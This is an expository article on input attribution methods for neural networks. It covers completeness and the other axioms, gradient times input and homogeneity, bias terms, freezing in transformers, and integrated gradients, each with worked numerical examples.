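# Input attribution for neural networks: how shares of an output are assigned to inputs, and when they are exact

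## What input attribution measures and what "exact" can mean

Input attribution is a family of methods that explain one output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a share of it. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier and tokens (words or word fragments) for a language model. When a model's summary states a fact that the document does not contain, or a model answers a prompt with instructions for causing harm, an investigator will want to know which part of the prompt accounts for the answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) counts both cases among the practical problems that depend on attribution, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as finding the "chief perpetrators of the response". The result is usually one number per prompt token, positive if the token raised the output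 and negative if it lowered it.

Researchers often call attributions exact. The word can refer to at least three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

### Score, baseline and shares

Input attribution treats the network as a function $f$ that takes $n$ input numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a single number. Real networks return many numbers; a language model, for example, produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The investigator therefore has to pick one number to explain, called the target score. For the invented fact in the summary, the target score could be the logit of the first false word.

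The gradient of $f$ contains, for each input $x_i$, the rate $\partial f / \partial x_i$ at which the target score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Standard software computes all $n$ rates in one backward pass through the network, which is a large part of why many attribution methods start from them.

A share must also be measured against a reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. In a network, a chosen input $x'$, called the baseline, represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for images, and a zero vector in place of each token for text. No real word corresponds to the zero vector, but they argue that it roughly represents an unimportant word because training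 tends to give such words small vectors. An attribution is then a vector $\phi(f, x, x') = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the target score relative to the baseline.

An input's contribution to an output is different from the output's sensitivity to that input, which is how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. If the person invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first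 investment produced 105,000 and the second 10,000. Ranking the investments by gradient correctly shows where to put an extra dollar, but gives the wrong order for how much each contributed to the final capital.

The two quantities do not even have the same units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, sensitivity comes in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The same study gives a nonlinear case, $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The gradient there is (1, 0), yet the sine term supplies none of the output and the cosine term supplies all of it. (This comparison measures each term against an output of zero. If the baseline were the input (0, 0) itself, nothing would have changed and there would be nothing to share out.)

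### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and their design has been fairly stable. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. Attribution depends on only a few of a transformer's parts.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers. Strictly speaking, the inputs to $f$ are therefore the coordinates of these vectors, and a token's attribution is the sum over its own coordinates. Each position in the text then carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every later component adds its output to it. The description goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer makes two such additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward block,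 or MLP:

$$u_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(N(x))_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(N(u_i)).$$

Here $N$ is a normalisation step that keeps the vectors at a steady size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero:

$$N(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2 + \epsilon}},$$

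where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a value vector $v_j$ from each position $j$ and adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j W_O$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. The head computes each weight by comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at position $j$, so the weights also depend on the input.

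The MLP works on one position at a time. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, note that most competitive models now use a gated form of it. With $\tilde{x}$ for the normalised vector and three learned matrices $W_G$, $W_U$ and $W_D$, the output is

$$\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde{x} W_G) \odot \tilde{x} W_U\big)\, W_D, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

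The first factor, the gate, controls how much of the second factor gets through. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Since the stream is a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes a logit as a sum of terms, one for each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding. This split is exact if we treat the divisor in the final normalisation as a fixed number.

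That last condition is an instance of freezing, which means treating a quantity that depends on the input as a constant, fixed at its value for this particular input. In a transformer, the obvious quantities to freeze are the attention weights, the gates and the divisors in the normalisation steps. Each multiplies or divides something else that also depends on the input, and this makes the network nonlinear. Jantsch and colleagues freeze the attention weights in their method, which makes the path through the value vectors linear. Freezing the gates and the divisors as well makes the whole network a linear function of the embeddings. The output of a linear function is easy to divide into shares, but this function generally matches the network only at the original input.

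### The axioms

An attribution is hard to check by looking at it. A strange result may come from a bad method, or from a sound method applied to a network that is doing something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated these cases, so they turned to properties that any reasonable method should have. Six such properties recur throughout the literature, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects them and several others in a common notation.

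| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to the change in the target score between baseline and input. | $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the scores differ, that feature gets a nonzero share. | $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$ imply $\phi_i \neq 0$ |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets nothing. | $f$ constant in $x_i$ implies $\phi_i = 0$ |
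| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. | $\phi(af + bg) = a\,\phi(f) + b\,\phi(g)$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal shares. | $f$ unchanged by swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$, with $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, implies $\phi_i = \phi_j$ |
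| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | $f(x) = g(x)$ for all $x$ implies $\phi(f) = \phi(g)$ |

Completeness is what lets a reader treat the numbers as amounts. In the words of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Without it, a share of 0.4 is larger than a share of 0.2 but is not 0.4 of anything. When computed attributions miss the total, the gap is the completeness residual,

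$$\Big|\sum_i \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\Big|.$$

The name of the sensitivity axiom is confusing, because the gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense but violates the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but it is flat above $x = 1$. The gradient at the input is therefore 0, and the only feature gets no credit for the rise. A complete method avoids this failure if it also gives no credit to features at their baseline value.

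Implementation invariance is motivated by the idea that credit for an output should not depend on how the function is implemented. Training can arrive at different sets of parameters that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for attributions to differ between them.

A few axioms are sometimes enough to determine the shares without choosing an attribution method. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), symmetry makes the two shares equal and completeness makes them sum to 1, so each is 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), the first feature is already at its baseline value, so the shares are (0, 1) if unchanged features get nothing. Both results are correct, each relative to its own baseline. For most functions, singling out one method requires more axioms and some restrictions on the kind of method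 allowed.

### Three meanings of "exact"

An attribution can be exact in its sum, in its computation, or as a removal effect. It is exact in its sum when the residual is zero, which is completeness. It is exact in its computation when the software calculates the quantity the method defines without sampling or numerical error. It is exact as a removal effect when $\phi_i$ equals the leave-one-out effect, the change in the target score when feature $i$ goes back to its baseline value and the other features keep their current values. An investigator who reads "this sentence contributed 3 units to the harmful answer" will very likely assume that deleting the sentence would lower the score by 3. That assumption is justified only if the attribution is exact as a removal effect and deleting the sentence is equivalent to setting it to the baseline.

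For the product $x_1 x_2$, no shares can both add up to the change in score and equal the effect of removing each feature. The shares (1/2, 1/2) have the right sum and involve no numerical error. But setting either feature to 0 takes the score from 1 to 0, so each removal effect is 1, twice the share. Reporting (1, 1) instead would match both removal effects, but those shares add up to 2, when the score rose by only 1.

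An attribution can be computed exactly and still measure the wrong quantity. In the example with the flat stretch, the gradient is 0 with no rounding error, but it accounts for none of the change. A suitable quantity may also take too many evaluations to compute exactly. Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Computing them directly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, or about a million for twenty features, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples a small part of the combinations and constrains the shares to add up to the correct total. The individual shares still carry sampling error, so a zero residual is no evidence that they are accurate.

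For other methods, the residual is informative. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from baseline to input. The method is complete in theory for a broad class of networks, but computers approximate the integral with a finite sum. They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its theoretical value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Nguyen ran a similar check on a linear model, where the right answer is known, and found a deviation below one part in 100,000.

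Ancona and colleagues connect the sum with removal effects through a property they call sensitivity-$n$. A method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the shares in the set add up to the drop in score when the whole set goes to baseline:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ at baseline}).$$

When $n = 1$, the property means that every share is a leave-one-out effect. When $n$ equals the total number of features $N$, it is completeness. They prove that the five methods they compare all satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. The intuition is that just $N$ shares have to predict the effects of removing any of $2^N - 1$ sets of features. A single method can satisfy the property without linearity if $f$ is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, because each feature's removal effect is then independent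 of the other features, and the effects add up to the total. Language models don't have this form, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

An attribution can still be useful when its shares do not add up to the score change. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model that sends each token through a few of many "expert" blocks, and the median residual was still 47% of the score change at 200 steps. Yet the resulting token rankings beat random rankings on 91% of the explained words when Nguyen deleted tokens in order of rank, and on 78% when Nguyen revealed them in that order. The size of the residual was at most weakly related to how well a ranking did. Beating random rankings is a low bar, and it tests only the order of the tokens, not the amounts assigned to them, but the order may be enough for someone who only wants to know where in the prompt to look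 first.

### A running example

A function of two inputs is enough to compare the main methods by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad x = (2, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

At the baseline, the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so the output is 0. At the input, both that quantity and the output are 2. A complete method has to divide these 2 units between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The inputs add up to 3 and the threshold subtracts 1, so the method must choose how much of that 1 to take from each input's share. The axioms do not determine this choice. The dummy axiom does not apply because both inputs affect the output, symmetry does not apply because the inputs have different values, and completeness requires only that $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$.

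Even an undisputed division of the output among the inputs would not show how each input's contribution passed through the network. If we knew that one sentence of a prompt contributed most of the score of a harmful answer, we would still not know which attention heads and MLP layers carried that contribution.

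## Gradient times input, and the networks for which it is exact

Early work on image classifiers used the gradient as the explanation, displaying the absolute value of each $\partial f / \partial x_i$ as a heatmap, or saliency map. Ancona and colleagues describe the map as marking the pixels that need to change least for the output to change most. Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

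Gradients make poor shares mainly because of saturation. A score is saturated when it no longer responds to a feature that made it high. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, for example, is saturated above $x = 1$. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the ReLU derivatives along it. Those derivatives are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so a single inactive unit makes the contribution of every path through it zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) links saturation to this product of zeros and ones, and notes that the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, then supply a large part of the output.

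### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value of the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For a token, gradient times input is the dot product of the token's embedding with the gradient of the target score with respect to that embedding. Researchers first proposed the product in 2016 to make heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues think some of the sharpness may come from multiplying the map by the image itself. They give a better reason for using the product, which is that it turns a sensitivity into a contribution.

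Gradient times input implicitly uses the zero vector as its baseline, since an input of 0 always gets a share of 0. For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$, the shares $w_i x_i$ add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, and each share equals the drop in output when that input is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they compared agreed on a very shallow classifier of film reviews, which was nearly linear.

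For other functions, the shares may not sum to the output. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is saturated at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is 0. Multiplying by the input still gives a share of $2 \times 0 = 0$, although the output is 1.

### When the shares add up

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions identifies the cases in which the sum is right. Suppose that scaling the input by any positive number $a$ scales the output by the same number, so that $f(ax) = a f(x)$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $a$. The left side gives $\sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, evaluated at $ax$, and the right side gives $f(x)$. Setting $a = 1$ yields

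$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x.$$

Letting $a$ shrink towards 0 also shows that $f(0) = 0$ if $f$ is continuous, so the shares add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, as completeness requires. Conversely, if the shares add up to $f(x)$ at every point, the derivative of $f(ax)/a$ with respect to $a$ is zero, so $f$ is homogeneous. Gradient times input is therefore complete everywhere only if $f$ is a homogeneous function plus a constant.

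A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. Matrix multiplication preserves this scaling, and so does a ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Positive scaling also leaves the sign of each unit's input unchanged, so the same units are active at every point between zero and $x$, and the network is a single linear function along that line. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove the identity $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$ for these networks by equating two expressions for $f((1+\varepsilon)x)$: $f(x) + \varepsilon f(x)$, from homogeneity, and $f(x) + \varepsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot x$, from a first-order Taylor expansion.

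The shares then sum exactly to the output and are computed without approximation, but an input's share need not equal the drop in output when that input is set to zero. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), the output is 1 and the shares are (2, −1). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, which is half of its share.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, showed how to build networks that meet the condition. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling, max pooling and leaky ReLUs all preserve scaling, so removing the bias terms makes many standard image classifiers homogeneous. They wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every training step, so that a penalty on the attributions could discourage a network from relying on unwanted features. In a homogeneous network, the gradient is constant on the line from zero to $x$,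 so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same shares as gradient times input, which takes one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds.

They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases, and measured how far gradient times input was from numerically computed integrated gradients:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference, without |
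|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from numerical error in the integration. With biases, the two methods give very different attributions. Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which surprised Hesse and colleagues because earlier work had found biases important. They don't claim that the drop will be small in every network, and they advise checking first. A network without biases must also output zero for a zero input, and the implicit zero baseline gives low shares to features near zero, which can be misleading.

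Homogeneity also keeps an image classifier's predictions the same when the contrast is lowered. Lowering the contrast multiplies all the normalised pixel values by a constant, which multiplies every class score by the same constant, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast of the test images, the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply, while the version without biases stayed as accurate as before.

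The theorem also covers functions that scale at a different rate. If $f(ax) = a^k f(x)$, where $k$ is called the degree, the same derivation gives $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = k f(x)$, so the gradient-times-input shares add up to $k$ times the output. Hesse and colleagues prove that for $k \geq 1$, dividing these shares by $k$ gives exactly the integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Functions of degree 0 and degree 2 both occur inside transformers.

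### What the biases account for

In the running example, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), the unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1). Gradient times input gives the shares (2, 1), which sum to 3, but the output rose only from 0 to 2. The completeness residual of 1 comes from the bias of −1.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that the biases $b$ of a ReLU network always account for the missing amount in this way:

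$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

Their proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Scaling the inputs and all the biases together scales the output by the same factor, so Euler's theorem applies to the inputs and biases combined. In the running example, the formula gives $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$.

The combined list of input and bias terms is called the full gradient. Its terms add up to the whole output, but they do not divide it among the inputs. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 0$, the input term is 0, the outer bias term is 1 and the inner bias term is −1. At $x = 2$, the same terms are 0, 1 and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the inner bias term changes from −1 to 0, so finding the input's contribution still requires working out what changed that term.

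Large networks have very many of these terms. Batch normalisation adds further biases because it subtracts stored averages, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. For a smooth activation function $\sigma$, they define an implicit bias as the difference between the activation and its linear part, $\sigma(z) - \sigma'(z)\,z$. With this definition, the input and bias terms sum to the output for any such network, but only because the definition assigns everything left over to a bias.

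FullGrad makes a heatmap for image networks by adding the bias terms of each convolutional layer to the input terms at the matching positions. It takes absolute values, rescales them and leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, so the map no longer sums exactly to the output. It still ranked pixels well. Blacking out the pixels it rated least important changed the output of a VGG-16 network less than blacking out those chosen by any of the four other methods tested. The map worked better without the absolute values on a task where the sign matters, turning handwritten 8s into 3s by deleting pixels.

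Srinivas and Fleuret added bias terms because they had found that a map with one number per input cannot satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, and they wanted both. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes $w \cdot x + b$ in each, with $w$ and $b$ fixed within the region. A method satisfies weak dependence if its map is the same for every input in a region. The gradient does, since it equals $w$ throughout the region. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one, and requires only that some fixed formula can recover $f(x)$ from the map and the input (or, with a baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$ from the two maps and the two inputs).

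The proof that these properties conflict is a counting argument. With $D$ inputs, the function in a region has $D + 1$ parameters, but the map has only $D$ numbers. Some different functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover the outputs of both from it. The argument also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, an unstated assumption in the proof. Without biases, the properties no longer conflict, because the $D$ weights determine the whole function and the formula for its output is $w \cdot x$.

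Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict using integrated gradients on a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are larger. From a zero baseline, the shares are (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points, so they find it counter-intuitive that $x_2$ gets more credit at (1.5, 1.5). The objection is weaker if the shares are meant to measure contribution, because $x_2$ has the greater effect along two thirds of the line from zero to (1.5, 1.5). As with the two investments, the sensitivity at the end of the line is a separate matter. Gradient times input gives (4.5, 1.5) at the same point. Both pairs of shares add up to the output of 6, so completeness alone is not a reason to prefer either.

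### Making a transformer linear at one input

Many current language models have no bias terms in their linear layers, yet they are far from homogeneous. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified the normalisation steps and attention heads as the main causes.

Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so scaling the vector up has almost no effect on the result. That is homogeneity of degree 0, and Euler's theorem then gives a sum of roughly zero. More precisely, if the shares just after the normalisation add up to some amount, the shares just before it add up to only

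$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

of that amount. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 survives. Since current models normalise the residual stream just before they compute the logits, gradient times input on the final stream adds up to almost nothing, whatever the logit is.

In an attention head, scaling every input by $a$ scales the value vectors by $a$, which alone would keep gradient times input exact. But it also scales each comparison between a query and a key by $a^2$, which changes the attention weights. Ali and colleagues show that the sum of the attributions then differs from the output by an amount that depends on how the comparison scores vary together with the vectors that the head averages. Both depend on the same tokens, so this difference is unlikely to be zero.

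The sums from gradient times input matched the actual outputs poorly on both a sentiment classifier and a transformer that recognises handwritten digits. On the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

Freezing solves both problems. It makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant, without changing the forward pass or the output, and takes one instruction (`detach()` in PyTorch). When Ali and colleagues froze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, the sums followed the outputs closely. They think the remaining bias terms explain the small gap.

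Freezing also improved the rankings. For text, Ali and colleagues started from a sequence of placeholder tokens, restored the original tokens in order of attribution, and averaged the probability of the correct class as they did so. On short film reviews, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Freezing both was best on all nine datasets, which included images and molecules, but freezing the normalisation gave most of the gain. Freezing attention alone made the score slightly worse on two of the nine, so this test gives much weaker support for freezing attention than for freezing normalisation.

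Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extends freezing to the activation functions and gates, which makes the whole model linear at a given input. The idea is to write each operation as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input itself, and then to freeze the matrix. With square brackets around the frozen parts and $r(z)$ for the divisor, the three main operations become

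$$\gamma \odot z \left[\frac{1}{r(z)}\right], \qquad \sum_{j \le i} [a_{ij}]\, v_j W_O, \qquad \big([\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde{x} W_G)] \odot \tilde{x} W_U\big) W_D.$$

Differentiating the frozen model with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of each token gives one matrix $J_i^+$ per token. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector:

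$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The model computes its logits from $y$, so the attribution of token $i$ for a given output token's logit is $u \cdot (J_i^+ x_i)$, where $u$ is that output token's unembedding vector. This is gradient times input on the frozen model. Golden took about 10 seconds to form the full matrices for an eight-token prompt on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but the attributions alone require only a single backward pass.

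Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrated the method on Phi 4, OLMo 2, Ministral and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. In double-precision arithmetic, the reconstructed vector matched the real one to a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Reconstruction with the ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, was far less accurate.

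That precision is a check on the code. Replacing a quantity with the value it already has cannot change the output, so a larger error would have meant a mistake in the implementation or a bias term that the method had missed. *DifFRACT* (2026) demonstrates how little such a match requires. It freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales in an image-generating transformer, and replaces the MLPs with trained approximations. It then adds back each approximation's stored error, so the result matches the original layer on that input however poor the approximation is. (Frozen models of this kind are the basis for some of the graphs used in pathway tracing.)

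Golden also has some evidence that the matrices carry meaning. Golden applied the matrices computed for the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of a new prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B. The model then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents three such examples as pilot results, so the evidence is suggestive but limited.

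The frozen model matches the real one at the chosen input but not in its neighbourhood. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient at one input remains correct for others in the same region. A transformer is only "pointwise" linear, in Golden's term, and its detached Jacobian is extremely different a short distance away. The frozen model's gradient is wrong even at the chosen input. For example, freezing $x_1$ at 3 in $f = x_1 x_2$ leaves $3x_2$. Both functions equal 6 at (3, 2), but if $x_1$ rises to 4, the true output becomes 8 and the frozen one stays at 6.

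Golden argues that the neighbourhood around an input matters less for language models, because their inputs always come from a finite list of token vectors. This is reasonable for describing a single prediction. It doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what the model would output without a certain word, because deleting or replacing a token changes the input so much that the frozen model no longer applies.

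### Several exact answers to one question

The product $x_1 x_2$ also shows that a correct sum leaves the shares undetermined. At (3, 2), with a zero baseline, there are 6 units to divide:

| Treatment | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_1$ at 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze $x_2$ at 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Freeze nothing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze nothing, then halve | 3 | 3 | 6 |

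The product has degree 2, so the shares from unfrozen gradient times input sum to twice the output. Halving them corrects the sum, and some methods that pass the output backward apply a similar half rule to products. However, only the unhalved shares, whose sum is wrong, match the removal effects, as with the same product at (1, 1).

Transformers contain many such products. In a gated MLP, Golden's method freezes the gate and passes all the credit through the other factor, $\tilde{x} W_U$. One could instead write the gate as $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$ and freeze both the fraction and $\tilde{x} W_U$, so that all the credit passes through $W_G$. The reconstruction would be equally accurate, but the tokens could get quite different shares.

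The choice of what to freeze also depends on how the network is written. Two networks can both compute $x_1 x_2$, one with $x_1$ as the gate and the other with $x_2$. Freezing the gate assigns the whole output to $x_2$ in the first network and to $x_1$ in the second, which violates implementation invariance. Ordinary gradient times input satisfies that axiom because it depends only on the function and its gradient, but its attributions don't have the correct sum that freezing gives.

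Freezing the attention weights makes them constants, so only the content that a head collects can get credit. Ali and colleagues note that the query side of the head receives a share of zero. In self-attention, the token that supplies the query also supplies a value vector, so it can still get credit for its own content. It gets none for directing the head to other tokens, although an investigator may well want to know about that effect.

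An attention head might average two values, $v_1 = 10$ and $v_2 = 0$, with weights $a$ and $1 - a$, where $a = 1/(1 + e^{-q})$ and the query input is $q = 5$. The output is about 9.93. If the weights are treated as constants, gradient times input assigns all 9.93 units to $v_1$ and none to $q$, although setting $q$ to zero would reduce the output to 5.

Something similar could happen when a prompt lists two people's phone numbers and asks for one of them. The name in the question determines which number the model copies. If the name affects the output only through queries, keys and the resulting attention weights, the frozen attribution gives the credit to the digits of the number and none to the name. It would show which text the model copied, but not why the model attended to that text rather than to the other number.

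## Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline

Gradient times input and freezing both use derivatives only at the input itself. Integrated gradients (IG) uses derivatives all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so an input that no longer affects a saturated score still gets credit for the part of the line where it did. Sarpong and Commey describe IG as the most widely used method that integrates gradients along a path.

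A number $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1 marks the position on the line, so that the point at $\alpha$ is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope of the target score with respect to $x_i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in $x_i$ from the baseline to the input. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the slope of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and $x$ changes by 2, so its share is 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

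In the running example, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the point at $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ and the quantity inside the ReLU is $3\alpha - 1$. The unit is inactive until $\alpha = 1/3$ and active for the last two thirds of the line, where the gradient is (1, 1). Both average rates are 2/3, so the shares are

$$\phi_1 = 2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

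and they sum to the correct total of 2. Gradient times input gave (2, 1), which is one unit too many. IG takes that unit from the two inputs in proportion to their size.

IG also gives some credit to the query in an attention head. In the earlier example, a head with a value $v_1 = 10$ and a query input $q = 5$ produced 9.93 units, and freezing the attention weights assigned all of them to $v_1$. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, IG assigns 8.63 units to $v_1$ and 1.31 to $q$. If the baseline sets $q$ to zero but keeps $v_1$ at 10, the output starts at 5, and $q$ gets the whole change of 4.93.

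### Why the shares add up

Write $g(\alpha)$ for the target score at the point $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the shares. Integrating the left side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

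$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues stated this result for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected proof requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The function must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

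Networks built from ReLUs and matrix multiplications satisfy the first condition but can fail the second on particular paths. Lerma and Lucas give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, whose partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$. IG is therefore undefined along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the function is written. If the ReLU's slope at 0 is set to 0, as is usual, the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, and the equivalent form $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives it all to $x_1$.

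Exact ties of this kind are rare, but near-ties make the shares unstable. At (1, 1.01) the whole output goes to $x_2$, and at (1.01, 1) it goes to $x_1$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that IG can be this sensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max functions, but not if the gradient is Lipschitz continuous.

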